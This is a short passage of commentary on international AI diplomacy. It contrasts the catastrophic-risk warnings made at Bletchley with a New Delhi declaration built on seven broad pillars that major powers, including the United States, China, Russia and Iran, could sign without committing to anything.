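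At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems. The New Delhi declaration covered subjects that were easier to accept. Its seven "pillars" include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy-efficient systems, and only one concerns secure and trusted AI. The United States, China, Russia and Iran could all sign it because it did not require any of them to stop anything they were doing.
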